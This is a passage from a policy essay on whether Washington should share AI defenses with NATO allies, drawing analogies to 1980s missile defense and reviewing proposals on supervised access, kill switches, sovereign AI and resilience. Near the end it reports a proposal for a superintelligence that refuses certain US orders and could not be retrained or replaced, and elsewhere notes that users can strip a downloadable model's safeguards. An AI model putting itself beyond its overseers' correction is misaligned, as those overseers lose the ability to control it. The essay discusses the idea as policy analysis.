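Giving allies all of its AI defenses would be risky for Washington, even if the defenses are easy to copy and sharing them could reassure the allies. An attacker can use a model that finds flaws for defenders to learn where to break in. If a thief copies the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, nobody can get them back. AISI notes that the developer of a downloadable model permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can remove its safeguards.

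More copies also mean more chances of a leak. Suppose each place holding the weights has a 1 percent chance of leaking them in a given year. With one copy in each of NATO's 32 countries, the chance of at least one leak that year would be more than a quarter. A leak would arm criminals and shorten whatever lead the alliance had over China.

Allies can use a model without having its weights. ENISA and the Glasswing members used Anthropic's systems without owning them, and a company can watch for misuse and close an account. Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on most AI companies would take only one unknown flaw in an iPhone or an office messaging program. If so, secrets may leak from those companies whether or not allies have access. The risk of leaks is therefore a good argument against giving allies copies of a model, but a much weaker one against letting allied defenders use it under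 supervision.

Supervised access is also the least reassuring arrangement for an ally, because Washington can end it overnight, whereas a Patriot battery that Germany has bought stays in Germany even if the two governments quarrel.

### The remedies of the 1980s, applied to AI

The allies had complained since Sentinel that Washington told them about missile defenses too late. Early consultation would matter more with AI, since allies could count American troops but cannot count breakthroughs in data analysis. Lalwani wants governments to include AI experts when they make nuclear policy. NATO could extend this to its Nuclear Planning Group, though a president would be reluctant to tell 31 allies that the United States had become able to find Russia's submarines, since a leak would lead Russia to start looking for countermeasures.

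Limits on AI would be harder to agree on. Thatcher relied on the ABM Treaty, which both superpowers had reasons to sign. Pimpale doubts that a country far ahead in AI would accept a treaty that would benefit only the countries behind it. Satellites and interceptors would still be fairly easy to count, but inspectors would find it harder to establish what a computer program can do.

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that rivals will restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance. They cite the ABM Treaty as a precedent and want states to agree not to fortify their data centers, so that the threat remains believable. Such an agreement would keep American computers vulnerable, much as Europeans once preferred America itself to be. It would give Europeans little control, because the threats the paper describes are mainly between superpowers.

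Forethought suggests that America's allies might eventually demand "kill switches", the means to destroy American data centers if Washington cut off their access. Europeans in the 1980s only wanted the United States to remain exposed to Soviet missiles. It is hard to imagine an alliance surviving a negotiation in which the allies asked for the ability to attack the United States themselves.

Forethought also proposes designing superintelligence to refuse to help the United States crush other countries. For this to bind a future president, Americans would have to give up the power to retrain or replace the system, which Forethought admits might seem insane to them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not abuse an overwhelming AI advantage. It finds this very difficult with adversaries who are already sure that it would,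 but more promising with those who are unsure. Most allies are presumably in the second group, though Denmark may have become less certain of American restraint since Trump's threats over Greenland.

More modestly, allies could ask Washington to promise six months' notice, as the ABM Treaty required for withdrawal, before ending their access to an AI system. If the gap that AISI measured persisted, open models would by then be nearly as capable as the system the allies were losing. The promise would be worth less in an emergency, when a government is most likely to break it.

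Guaranteed access to AI defenses is the modern form of shared coverage, equivalent to Wörner's defended airfields. Leicht, in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, argues that most advanced economies depend on foreign defensive systems for protection from AI threats. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, advise such countries to compete at putting the best AI to use rather than at building it. This strategy makes them dependent on imports, and Leicht and Ball leave open which contracts and institutions could guarantee a lasting supply.

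Forethought recommends that allies host data centers for American companies in return for guaranteed access. The host would gain leverage because it could seize the machines or switch them off. But if rivals sabotage threatening AI projects, a data center in Yorkshire would give them a reason to attack Yorkshire, as the radar at Fylingdales gave the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centers far from cities for this reason, which is harder in a densely populated country like the Netherlands than in the United States.

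Joint research gave Britain contracts but little influence over SDI. Testing AI models may give an ally more influence, because AISI's skills were useful to American companies and it learned early what their models could do. But AISI was evidently not indispensable, since it apparently lost its early access for a time in 2026. *Allies and partners*, an Atlantic Council paper (Scott and Pan 2026), calls for shared public institutions and common standards. These might make it more awkward for Washington to exclude a partner, though Australia was excluded in June despite belonging to the Five Eyes partnership.

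The allies could also build more for themselves, as they did with EUREKA. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI", national strategies for influencing, developing and using the technology. Brookings suggests pooling the parts that need scale while each country keeps control of how it uses them. Forethought advises against trying to match the leading American models, which it thinks would be very hard. Downloadable models are a cheaper way to gain independence, because no foreign government can switch them off. But the leading ones in AISI's tests were Chinese, so Europeans would be relying on Chinese software to protect themselves against shifts in American policy.

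Countries can get some protection without having the best AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND study, advises the United States to make itself more resilient and prepare to counter hostile AI instead of concentrating on winning the race. European governments could follow this advice by replacing old software and keeping manual controls for power grids.

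They would also have to protect the British and French nuclear forces, which matter most if the American guarantee fails. All of Britain's nuclear weapons are on submarines, and sensors that could find Russian submarines could also find British ones if Moscow obtained the technology. Underwater decoys and quieter submarines might do for the British force what Chevaline did for Polaris. Winter-Levy thinks that states can often protect their ability to retaliate without having the most advanced technology.
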